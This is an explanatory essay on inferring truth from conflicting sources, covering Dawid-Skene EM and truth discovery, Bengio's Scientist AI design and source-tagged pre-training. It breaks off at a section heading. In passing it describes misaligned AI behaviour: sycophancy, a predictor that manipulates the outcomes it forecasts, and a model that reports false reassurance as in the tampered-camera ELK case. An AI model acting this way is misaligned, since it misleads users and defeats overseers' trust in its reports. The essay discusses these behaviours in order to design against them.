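Source A asserts X with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false, so its assertion multiplies the odds of X by 9. Source B denies X with probability 0.4 if X is true and 0.6 if it is false, so its denial multiplies the odds by 2/3, and C's denial does the same. Starting from even odds, the result is 9 × (2/3)² = 4, so X has a probability of 0.8 even though two of the three sources deny it. X would become less likely than not if at least six independent sources like B denied it.

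Suppose instead that C copied B. Once B has denied X, C's denial is certain whether X is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1. The odds are then 9 × 2/3 = 6, and the probability is about 0.86. Six deniers who all copied B would also leave the probability at 0.86, whereas six independent ones would lower it to 0.44. Much of the web consists of copies, so counting the pages that repeat a claim can greatly overstate the evidence for it.

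### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In the example, we knew how reliable the sources were. Usually we don't, but we can infer it from patterns of agreement among them. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) prove a general version of this in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, and the simplest case can be proved in a few lines.

Suppose A, B and C have each judged thousands of claims, half of them true, and each source is equally accurate on true and false claims. Write *a* = 2*r* − 1 for a source's advantage over guessing, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B and C. If two sources err independently, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their advantages. A and B agree on 58% of claims and disagree on 42%, a difference of 0.16. A and C show the same difference. B and C agree on 52% and disagree on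 48%, a difference of 0.04. An analyst who saw only these rates could calculate

*a*² for A = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64,

so A's advantage is 0.8 and its reliability 90%, without checking a single claim.

Dawid and Skene (1979) had given a more general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate doctors' error rates from patient records when the patient's true condition was unknown. In their example, five anaesthetists graded patients from 1 to 4. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011) reanalyse this example in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*.

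The method gives each doctor a table of error rates, in which *θ*(*k*, *l*) is the probability that the doctor writes grade *l* when the true grade is *k*. A table can record that a doctor often mistakes 3 for 4 but never 1 for 2, which a single reliability score cannot. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Give each patient a starting probability for each grade, such as the share of doctors who chose it.
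2. Fill in each doctor's table as if these probabilities were fractional patients. If a patient has a 70% chance of being a true 2 and the doctor wrote 3, add 0.7 to the doctor's count of "wrote 3, truth was 2". Divide each count by the total for that true grade to get *θ*(*k*, *l*).
3. Estimate how common each true grade is by averaging its probability over all patients.
4. Recalculate each patient's probabilities with Bayes' rule. The probability of grade *k* is proportional to how common *k* is, times the *θ*(*k*, *l*) of every doctor for the grade *l* that the doctor wrote.
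5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Doctors who often agree with the emerging consensus gain influence over it, and the consensus shifts towards them. This is an example of *expectation maximisation*, or EM, which alternates between estimating hidden values and estimating the parameters that best explain them.

The result depends on where the algorithm starts. If every patient begins with equal probabilities for all four grades, step 2 produces tables in which the true grade makes no difference, and step 4 returns the same equal probabilities. From other starting points, EM may settle on a solution that no small change improves but that isn't the best overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduce this problem in *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) by first estimating the tables from patterns of agreement and then running EM from there.

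The algorithm can also be too confident. One of the anaesthetists graded each patient three times, so patient 36 received seven ratings, four 3s and three 4s. Dawid and Skene's estimates gave a 100% probability that the true grade was 4. Zhao and colleagues object that only one patient received a 4 from everyone, so there was little evidence of how the doctors graded true 4s. Their own variant gave a 73% probability of grade 3. Nobody knows the true grade, but certainty is hard to justify when the ratings are so split. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) report in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the classical algorithm often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Their software avoids this by adding a weak prior, roughly equivalent to having already seen each rater judge eight cases of each grade and get 60% of them right.

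### Truth discovery on the web

Computer scientists apply the same idea to conflicting information from websites and databases, under the name *truth discovery*. They rate a source highly if it often supplies accepted values, and accept a value if highly rated sources supply it. In an example from Li and colleagues, the top Google results gave several heights for Mount Everest. The most frequent was 29,035 feet, but Wikipedia gave 29,029 feet, the accepted figure at the time.

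Majority voting does badly when good sources are rare. Li and colleagues cite a project that used 18 systems to extract facts from documents, where 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of the systems. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of a crowd are spammers. As the number of workers grows, the error rate of Dawid and Skene's method falls exponentially, but majority voting keeps making errors.

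Li and colleagues illustrate truth discovery with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

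A majority vote puts Obama's birth in Kenya and gives no answer for Gandhi's. According to Li and colleagues, truth discovery would rate Source 2 the most reliable and correctly choose Hawaii and Porbandar. But these six rows are not enough to support that choice. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other three times, and Source 1 agrees once with each of them, so the pattern gives no reason to prefer Source 2 to Source 3. If we know from elsewhere that Obama was born in Hawaii, then we know Source 3 made a mistake that Source 2 didn't, which favours Source 2 on Gandhi as well.

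### Recent uses with language models

Researchers now often use language models as annotators. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's model when several language models disagree a lot about how to label a text, or when one of them seems to have its own bias, such as always scoring too high. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) applies a related method to language models that judge which of two answers is better. The method estimates the quality of the models under test together with each judge's ability to tell good answers from bad, and gives weak judges less weight. The paper assumes that judges err independently and leaves shared biases to future work, which is a serious gap because models that learned from similar text may well make the same mistakes.

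Other projects start from some trusted labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) merges labels from two language models and sets the starting values from 400 human labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, fixes the answers for a trusted subset of its items and gives its in-house experts a strong prior.

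In all these projects, a few annotators answer the same kind of question many times. Ordinary text is much harder to use, because someone has to work out which claim each sentence makes and recognise that "29,029 feet" and "8,848 metres" are the same answer. Most authors also say very little about any one subject, and Li and colleagues note that one or two claims are too few to estimate a source's reliability accurately. A language model would have to estimate the reliability of *kinds* of source instead, which is one reason to label training text with its source.

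### Why statements alone cannot settle the matter

The calculation of A's reliability used the positive square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. The negative root, −0.8, fits the same agreement rates and would mean that A is right 10% of the time instead of 90%. B and C would then be right 40% of the time, so A's assertion would count against X and the two denials would count in its favour. The probability of X would be 0.20 instead of 0.80.

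No amount of data of this kind can tell the two readings apart. The overall probability of a set of statements is

*p* *L*(1) + (1 − *p*) *L*(0).

If we swap "true" with "false" and every source's reliability with its error rate, the two terms in the likelihood trade places and their sum stays the same. Statisticians call a model *non-identifiable* when different settings fit every possible dataset equally well. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) show in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* that the same kind of swap works with any number of categories. With four categories, there are 24 ways to arrange the labels, all with the same likelihood.

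The ambiguity is worse with too few sources. If a single source calls 60% of claims true, it may be that 60% are true and the source makes no errors, or that all are true and the source misses 40% of them. Two sources are still not enough, as *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* notes in arguing for three observers. For yes-or-no claims, two sources produce four patterns of answers, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of true claims, and each source's error rates on true and on false claims. With a third source, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. The GitHub study had only two language models, so its human labels and priors had to supply the missing information.

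Even three sources are enough only if they err independently. Suppose that C always copies B. The two now always agree, so the difference for that pair is 1 instead of 0.04. The formula then gives A an advantage of 0.16, or a reliability of 58%, and gives B and C a reliability of 100%. An analyst who didn't know about the copying would conclude that A, the best source, was only slightly better than chance and that B and C, the two poor ones, were always right.

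A misconception that all sources share has the same effect, even if nobody copied anyone. Suppose ten sources, each right 90% of the time, all assert X. With an even prior and independent errors, the odds in favour of X are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. But suppose 5% of false claims are popular misconceptions that all ten sources repeat. The probability that they all assert X is then about 0.35 if X is true and 0.05 if it is false, so the odds drop to about 7 to 1. We can't tell from the statements whether the right figure is 5% or zero, because sources all agree on a universal misconception just as they do on a universally known fact.

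To account for errors that a group of sources shares, one could add another hidden variable for what the group believes. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) does this and notes that the larger model is in general not identifiable. The group's belief and the truth are both hidden causes of what the group says, so a variable meant to represent one can end up representing the other.

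*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests that ordinary language-model training has a similar weakness. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the training frequencies would score 50%.

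When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of pairs. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and slightly closer to 50% after Krestnikov allowed for the wrong solutions being shorter. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. When wrong solutions from a consistent rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the models preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs. One false rule of a different design was an exception. The correct solution was preferred in 55.6% of pairs, and Krestnikov couldn't explain why. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from more varied text. Still, the results fit the theory that training partly filters out errors that vary at random, but usually not errors that follow a pattern.

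### What breaks the tie

The weakest remedy is to assume something about how reliable the sources are. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the sources are better than chance, which rules out the reading in which A is right 10% of the time. Swartz and colleagues consider several such constraints, including one that makes each true category more likely to receive its own label than any other. These assumptions are reasonable for doctors grading patients, but riskier for questions that attract propaganda or folklore, where most sources may be wrong. More text may not correct a bad assumption of this kind because, as Swartz and colleagues warn, even a very large sample may not override the prior where the data can't distinguish two settings.

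Independent sources give stronger evidence, but someone has to establish that they are independent. Shared mistakes are the usual sign of copying. If two sites give the same wrong birthplace, the error probably has a single origin. Li and colleagues note that this test fails when a site copies from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) prove in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that one well-trained annotator who has judged some of the same items as each of the others can be enough to recover all the others' error rates. The proof doesn't require knowing in advance which annotator this is, but it assumes that the annotators' errors are independent.

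The strongest remedy is to use facts that don't depend on anyone's word, such as direct measurements, program outputs and formally checked proofs. They fix *T* for some claims, and we can then use those claims to judge which sources to trust on others. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later account of Bengio and colleagues' proposal, uses such facts to train the model directly on what is true, and treats "X is true" as a latent variable behind each record that someone asserted X.

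Known facts help us infer unknown ones only if sources are about as reliable on both. Most truth-discovery methods assume that a source is equally reliable on everything, though some estimate its reliability separately for each subject. The known facts must also include some that most people get wrong, as in tests of truth probes. To estimate how common shared misconceptions are, one could check a random sample of the claims that all ten sources assert and count the false ones. But the result would hold only for claims like those in the sample, and this kind of inference is most needed for claims that nobody can check.

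## How would Scientist AI separate claims from facts?

Scientist AI is a design for a system that learns from established facts and from records of what people have said, then estimates how likely any statement is to be true. It treats statements as evidence about hidden facts, and is meant to do this for all the text that ordinary language models learn from. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million in philanthropic funding. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* describes the system as still under construction.

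In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed, without equations, a world model that would generate theories about causes and an inference machine that would use them to answer questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026) adds formal definitions and renames the parts. A *Predictor* estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an *Explainer* proposes hidden facts that might account for what the Predictor has to explain. The paper reports no experiments. It specifies what the training data must look like but gives no completed algorithm for producing them.

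### Two kinds of record

Scientist AI works with statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is neither, and "Red is the best color" expresses a preference. Attaching a speaker makes both usable, because it is either true or false that Yoshua said "Hello!" The same step lets the system learn from moral disputes without settling them, because people who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true at all still agree that someone said it.

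*Epistemic contextualization* is the process of rewriting raw text as statements of this sort. Definition 3.22 of the 2026 paper requires every record in a contextualized dataset to show, by its form, which of these it is:

- A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the result of running a computation, or a proven statement.
- A *communication act* records that a named agent uttered something, along with the source, venue and time. It may also identify the utterance as a claim about the world.

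Scientist AI would treat anything that isn't clearly a factual observation as a communication act by default. It would reserve *factual syntax* for factual observations and for hypotheses about the world whose truth is unknown.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio called the process by an earlier name, "truthification", because it turns text that may be false into true records. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun goes round the Earth, which is false, though it is true that he wrote it.

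### One claim from raw text to probability

The Flat Earth Society's FAQ includes the claim "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". This is meant to explain, without gravity, why dropped objects speed up at about that rate. The 2026 paper uses the claim as an example, which the system would process as follows.

**Contextualization.** In raw text, the sentence has the same form as a sentence in a physics textbook. The contextualization software would store it as a communication act, with the society's FAQ as the source and 2025 as the date. This record would be true even though the claim is false.

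Under Requirement 4.6, when a query involves a communication act that asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim as a variable among its hidden explanations. The sentence about the Earth therefore enters the system a second time, in factual syntax, as a hypothesis. The Explainer can add other hypotheses, such as that the society needs a substitute for gravity.

The Predictor gives each hypothesis a probability. The society would probably publish its flat-Earth claim whether or not it was true, so the record of that claim is almost no evidence for it. A falling ball doesn't help either, because it would look the same if the ground were accelerating up to meet it. Measurements from different places are more informative. Objects fall with an acceleration of about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles, whereas a flat Earth accelerating upward as one piece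 would give the same figure everywhere. According to the paper, the claim should end up with a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the data.

A user can ask about the claim in two ways. If the user asks in factual syntax whether the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the Predictor should return a probability near 0%. If the user asks whether the society's FAQ said so in 2025, the probability should be near 100%. Bengio says in the talk that a query about what somebody would say gets the same kind of answer an ordinary language model gives. The separate forms are meant to let users choose which question they are asking.

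A surrounding program then releases the probability, unless the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm too much.

### What the Explainer adds

The Predictor can answer a query in one step or use the Explainer to reason at greater length. In the longer method, the Explainer proposes several small sets of hidden statements relevant to the query. For each set, the Predictor assigns truth values to the statements according to its own probabilities and works out the answer. It then averages the results. For example, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof, and a good sketch can justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than a quick guess would.

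The Explainer also matters during training, because most claims in the Predictor's data aren't labeled as true or false. When the Explainer proposes "X is true" as a reason that someone wrote X, the Predictor has to assign that hypothesis a probability, and training can adjust the probability according to how well the hypothesis helps explain the records.

The Explainer does not have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor evaluates everything it proposes. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes generate misleading or self-serving arguments. It could still cause mistakes by omitting an explanation. If fifty websites copied a claim from one another and the Explainer never proposes copying, the Predictor may count the websites as fifty independent sources. Bengio and colleagues concede that no feasible search can guarantee finding every good theory. They suggest supplying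 all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that the system at least considers the explanations people have already thought of.

### Why facts should explain more than imitation does

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of copies of the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on it would learn to repeat the claim, and every further copy would make the problem worse. With a contextualized dataset, the system would instead learn something about the people who wrote each copy.

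Labels don't guarantee this result, because a system might predict very well who says the Earth is flat without ever working out its shape. The design therefore depends on what the 2026 paper calls *factual latent dominance* (Assumption 4.10). This is the assumption that, given enough data, the causal models that best account for the records will typically use hidden facts as central explanations. The paper offers three arguments for it:

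- What people say usually depends on what they believe, and what they believe usually depends on how the world is. A model that includes the underlying facts should therefore predict statements better than one that starts from the statements.
- One fact can explain many statements. If a compound has a certain property, that explains why people in unrelated settings report it, whereas a model without the fact has to account for each setting separately.
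- Facts constrain one another. One person can say the Earth is flat and another that it is round, and both records will be true. The two claims cannot both be true, so evidence about one affects the other throughout the dataset.

These arguments are strongest for facts that leave many kinds of trace, such as the shape of the Earth. They are weaker for popular errors, because what people believe is also a hidden fact about the world. "Most people think X" can be written in factual syntax, and it explains why people say X more directly than X itself does. Requirement 4.6 ensures that the Explainer proposes X, but a model could still explain the records mostly through public opinion. Krestnikov's small models add to this doubt, because they favoured correct solutions over random errors but usually not over errors from a consistent rule.

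The design also needs the Predictor to understand its queries. Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough contextualized data and computation, the Predictor won't confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement unless the data rule it out. The paper's main evidence is that existing language models understand language well, and it argues that Scientist AI could learn everything they learn. For example, one could find how likely a document is to continue with the word "flat" by asking for the probability that its text is one of the possible texts that continue that way. A Predictor that answered such queries accurately would have to know what an ordinary language model knows. This shows that contextualizing data needn't lose information, but not that training on contextualized data would work as well in practice.

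### Why it should resist sycophancy

Chatbots learn to flatter partly because their training rewards answers that people like. Scientist AI would use *consequence-invariant training*, which never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Requirement 3.36 applies this rule to the training objective, each update, and the choice of which saved version of the model to keep. A user's approval is an effect of an answer, so it cannot affect the Predictor's score, which depends only on how well the Predictor's probabilities fit a fixed dataset.

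The rule also addresses a predictor's incentive to influence the events it predicts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil who wants to predict a World Cup result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. A predictor rewarded when its predictions turn out to be correct would have a similar incentive. Under the rule, the Predictor may still forecast what its answers will cause, but training cannot favour it for causing one outcome over another.

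Separating claims from facts provides a second defence. If a user writes "I believe the Earth is accelerating upward", the system should record that the user said so and treat the Earth's motion as a separate question. LawZero therefore expects that adding "I believe" will not be enough to make the system agree. The user's opinion might still change the probability the system gives the claim, as it should if the user is an expert, but only to the extent that the opinion is evidence.

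This defence fails if the software around the Predictor supplies the user's opinion as a fact. The Predictor estimates the probability of one statement assuming that another is true, so it would take the opinion as given and agree. The 2026 paper requires new documents to pass through contextualization before they reach the Predictor, but LawZero has not yet shown that the defence works on real conversations.

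The paper also proves an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar training scores, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, but in practice nobody can compute either one directly.

### Subjects where almost everything is a claim

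Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all the records would be communication acts. For example, the evidence on whether a long-dead politician took a bribe might consist of memoirs, denials and newspaper reports, with no measurement to settle the question. If the Predictor's training data contains almost no political statements in factual syntax, it may not learn to use that syntax for politics.

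The 2026 paper's answer is that Requirement 4.6 gives the Predictor practice in every subject. Whenever a memoir claims that the politician took the money, the Predictor has to estimate whether he did. Measurements and proofs elsewhere in the data also train it directly to use factual syntax, and the structure of language should help it use that syntax in new subjects.

The reply explains how the Predictor could learn to give probabilities about politics, but explains less fully why those probabilities would be right. Training can show whether assigning a 90% probability to bribery helped predict what people wrote. If every source repeated the same false rumour, the rumour and the truth could predict the records equally well. This identifiability problem affects all inference from statements alone.

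The paper's accuracy results are therefore limited. Under these results, the Predictor will approach the right classification of statements whose truth follows from the observed data, given enough data and computation. Most statements are not of this kind, according to the paper, and for these the goal is the right probability given the evidence. "The probability that he took a bribe is between 0.6 and 0.7" is true or false once the data and the starting assumptions are fixed, even if nobody can ever establish whether he took it. A perfect Scientist AI might therefore answer 0.65 indefinitely, which would be honest but would leave many of the questions people care about unresolved.

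### Who decides what counts as a fact?

The designers of the contextualization process decide which records get factual syntax, and the published accounts differ on which records qualify. The 2026 paper limits its definition to measurements, computations and proofs, and counts scientific theories as communication acts. Yet its example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a conclusion from many measurements. LawZero also lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. In his talk, Bengio counts even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

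Whether a statement is labeled as a fact or as a communication act matters because the ideal Predictor treats everything in its dataset as true. If a false statement is labeled as a fact, its probability is 100%, and no contrary evidence in the dataset can lower it. Labeling a true statement as a communication act does less damage, because the system can still infer that the statement is true. It is therefore sensible to label statements as communication acts when in doubt. But a very strict rule about what counts as a fact would leave few facts for judging the claims, and even a thermometer reading usually reaches a dataset through somebody's report.

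The paper acknowledges that contextualization may introduce rare errors. It recommends checking data quality and, in safety-critical uses, expressing more uncertainty or refusing to answer more often. Those checks could not rely on the Predictor's ideal probabilities, because these would show no doubt about a false statement labeled as a fact.

Someone could also attack the process. Bengio points out that a falsehood planted on a website would normally enter the dataset only as a claim made on that website. The pipeline would still need to verify that the page came from that website. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prevent attacks on the contextualization software itself or systematic distortion of the training data.

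### Could "true" come to mean something else?

Writing a hypothesis in factual syntax doesn't determine how the Predictor interprets it. During training, the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "reputable sources accept X". The two readings would agree on most questions and differ only where reputable sources were wrong.

The 2026 paper proposes an answer called *semantic anchoring*. The same words name the hypothesis and the content of everyone's claims about it, so its meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations, implications, contradictions and measurements across the whole dataset. A wrong meaning would make the data harder to compress, so training should discourage it. Where the anchoring is weak, the Predictor should express uncertainty about the meaning instead of settling on a wrong one.

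A deviant meaning that matched respectable opinion would escape much of this pressure. It would pass the logical checks, as Herrmann and Levinstein's "believed by most Westerners" does, and would also survive translation and paraphrase. Only measurements and proofs that contradict the accepted view would count against it, and these are scarce in the subjects where the Predictor would need them.

When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this one. He said he had arguments that the meanings shouldn't drift but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested comparing the meanings with those of a normal language model. That would catch gross misunderstandings, but it might miss the error described here, since a normal language model may also confuse what is true with what people accept.

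The paper adds that drift is dangerous only if many errors combine to allow the same harm. That may be a reasonable argument about catastrophe, but a system that used "true" to mean "widely accepted" would have failed to separate facts from claims even if it never caused harm.

### Knowledge that never reaches words

The Predictor might also hold information that it cannot put into statements, which is a form of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The 2026 paper claims to reduce this problem but accepts that a network could still contain beliefs that no statement expresses. Because the hidden variables have names in ordinary language, users can ask about them directly. When the Predictor uses the Explainer, its answer has to follow from the probabilities of the stated explanations, and training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusion.

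Bengio argues that this needn't make the system unsafe. He describes a Predictor that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. At worst, it would label a statement "unknown" despite having internally identified it as true. Its confident answers would remain reliable, and a cautious operator would refuse any action whose safety was unknown.

This argument relies on a property the paper calls *epistemic caution*. The paper compares the Predictor with an ideal reasoner that has the same data and starting assumptions. At a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the ideal reasoner would give it less than 90%, or below 5% when the ideal reasoner would give it more than 10%. The paper proves that such failures become rare as training continues.

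The proof assumes, however, that the Predictor's answers converge on the ideal ones for the queries it will receive. In the example of the diamond and the tampered camera, a human simulator would confidently report that the diamond was safe. A Predictor that behaved this way wouldn't have converged, so the assumption excludes the case that makes the problem difficult. Experiments would be needed to show whether training on contextualized data excludes it too.

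### How to test the design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls its assumptions about facts and language empirical premises and proposes ways to test them. Researchers could ask about the same claim in both syntaxes and check that the answers differ where they should. They could reword or translate queries, look for contradictions, and inspect the explanations the Explainer produces. They could also test factual syntax on the kinds of statement that appear in training mostly as communication acts.

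The full design calls for training a Predictor from scratch. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also planned a quicker version that would fine-tune an existing language model to judge the risks of another AI's actions. The 2026 paper suggests that fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data could provide early evidence about whether the approach improves accuracy and safety. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales. As of early December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published an implementation or experimental results for this design.

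The most informative experiment would use claims that most sources get wrong but measurements can settle. Researchers could remove those measurements from the training data, keep everything people said, and query the claims in factual syntax. A Predictor that learned to infer facts should do better on these claims than one that learned what people accept, provided the remaining data contained enough indirect evidence to infer the right answers.

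## What does labelling training text with its source change?

Building Scientist AI would mean rewriting all of a model's training text. Developers can make a much smaller change by putting a *provenance tag*, a label that states where a text came from, in front of each document. Finding the source often takes no extra work, because collections of web pages usually record each page's address. Yet Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers normally remove source, author and date before pre-training. A model trained on the bare text has to infer from the wording alone whether a passage comes from an encyclopedia or a joke site.

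Tags might improve three things, and a study that finds one improvement may show nothing about the other two:

- *Prediction* improves if the model gives a higher probability to new text, or to the right options in general-knowledge tests.
- *Steering* improves if changing the tag in a prompt changes the output in the intended way.
- *Unlabelled truthfulness* improves if the model asserts fewer falsehoods when a user asks a plain question with no tag.

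Only the last of these would mean that tags had made the model's ordinary answers depend more on what is true and less on what people say.

### How a tag enters training

The idea goes back to CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues built in 2019. They put "control codes", such as the website a text came from, before the training documents, and users could then put the same codes before a prompt to choose a kind of text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, turned this into a general recipe for pre-training, which they call MeCo:

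1. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. The model predicts the document's tokens with that line in view. If *c* is the tag and *x*₁, *x*₂, … are the tokens, the penalty is the sum of −log *P*(*x*ₜ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over the document. The tag's own tokens don't count towards it.
3. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trains on documents without tags.

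The cooldown is necessary because a model trained only on tagged text does badly when the tags are missing. When Gao and colleagues skipped the cooldown, a 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without tags and 56.7% for one trained with tags and a cooldown.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the smashed mirror, all 60 sentences about bad luck came from a folklore site and all 40 about sweeping up the glass came from a housekeeping site. If each sentence is labelled with its site's address, the model can predict the continuation with certainty, so its average penalty on this choice falls from about 0.67 to zero. A user who puts one of the addresses in a prompt should then get that site's answer.

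Without an address, however, the model still gets the lowest penalty by giving bad luck a probability of 60%, and the cooldown trains it on text without addresses. The training objective therefore rewards the model for using labels to predict text, which makes steering possible, but it doesn't directly reward truthful answers when there is no label. If labels make those answers more truthful, the cause must be how the model generalises. For example, it might learn to rely less on the folklore site when it answers questions.

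### What MeCo improved

Gao and colleagues trained models of four sizes on filtered web text, mostly from a collection called DCLM. Each model learned from 160 billion tokens, except the largest, which learned from 80 billion. They compared each with an ordinary model that had learned from the same amount of text, and tested both without tags. One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. The scores are percentages:

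| Parameters | Training text | Ten-test average, ordinary | Ten-test average, MeCo | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
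| 8 billion | DCLM | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The average rose in every case, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points. An ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters needed 240 billion tokens to reach the 56.7% that MeCo reached with 160 billion, so the paper reports a headline saving of 33%. MeCo improved how often models picked the right answer, but not how well they predicted text they hadn't seen. *Perplexity*, the exponential of the average penalty per token, measures how badly a model predicts such text, and it was 13.3 with MeCo and 13.2 without.

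MeCo improved TruthfulQA scores at 1.6 billion parameters on all three collections of text, but scores fell at the other three sizes. The gain at 1.6 billion also depended on the form of the tag. When Gao and colleagues used each page's full address instead of just the site's name, the model scored 35.6%, hardly better than the ordinary model's 35.2%.

The researchers ran each experiment once, so some of the results may be due to chance. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of one ordinary run on three different sets of documents, and TruthfulQA scores ranged from 34.7% to 35.5%. The three runs shared the first nine-tenths of their training, so this range probably understates how much separate runs would differ.

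It's also unclear what a higher TruthfulQA score means for models this small. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.1% after 16 billion tokens to 35.2% after 160 billion, while its average on the ten tests rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. The model that skipped the cooldown did worst overall but had the best TruthfulQA score of its group, 41.0%. A model can evidently do well on this test because it has learned less of what people say, as the smallest models did in Lin and colleagues' original study. MeCo's 1.6-billion-parameter models did better overall than the ordinary ones, so this can't fully explain their gain. But the scores give little reason to think that tags reliably make unlabelled answers more truthful.

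There is better evidence that source labels can steer a model. Gao and colleagues tested their 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on everyday reasoning, with no worked examples in the prompt. It scored 54.7% without a web address in the prompt, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. Putting Wikipedia's address in front also made freely generated text less toxic, according to an automatic classifier. The ordinary model's text became less toxic too, but by a smaller amount.

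The address need not exist. Gao and colleagues invented one for each test, such as "www.factcheckfun.com" for TruthfulQA. That one raised MeCo's score from 38.5 to 40.1%, but it raised the ordinary model's score by slightly more, from 35.2 to 37.1%. On this test, then, training with tags did not make the model respond better to a tag that suggested fact-checking. (Whether asking for a truthful speaker works in general is a separate question.)

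### Why scrambled addresses work

When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with its own random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", MeCo's ten-test average was 56.7%, the same as with real addresses. This suggests that the gains don't depend on the model learning what "wikipedia.org" stands for and giving Wikipedia's text more weight. Short topic labels written by another language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%, and keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%.

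The tag therefore only has to show which documents belong together, not whose they are, provided the groups are reasonably fine-grained. Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why grouping helps. The model may learn which groups are useful and prioritise them, or it may just store a varied collection in a more orderly way, without distinguishing the groups by quality.

Under the first hypothesis, tags could eventually make a model give less weight to unreliable sources. Under the second, tags would make the model better at telling a flat-earth forum from a physics textbook, but would give it no more reason to favour the textbook's claims. The experiment with scrambled addresses is compatible with both, because a random string can still become a sign of reliability if the documents that carry it consistently agree with the rest of the training text.

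### When tags do not help

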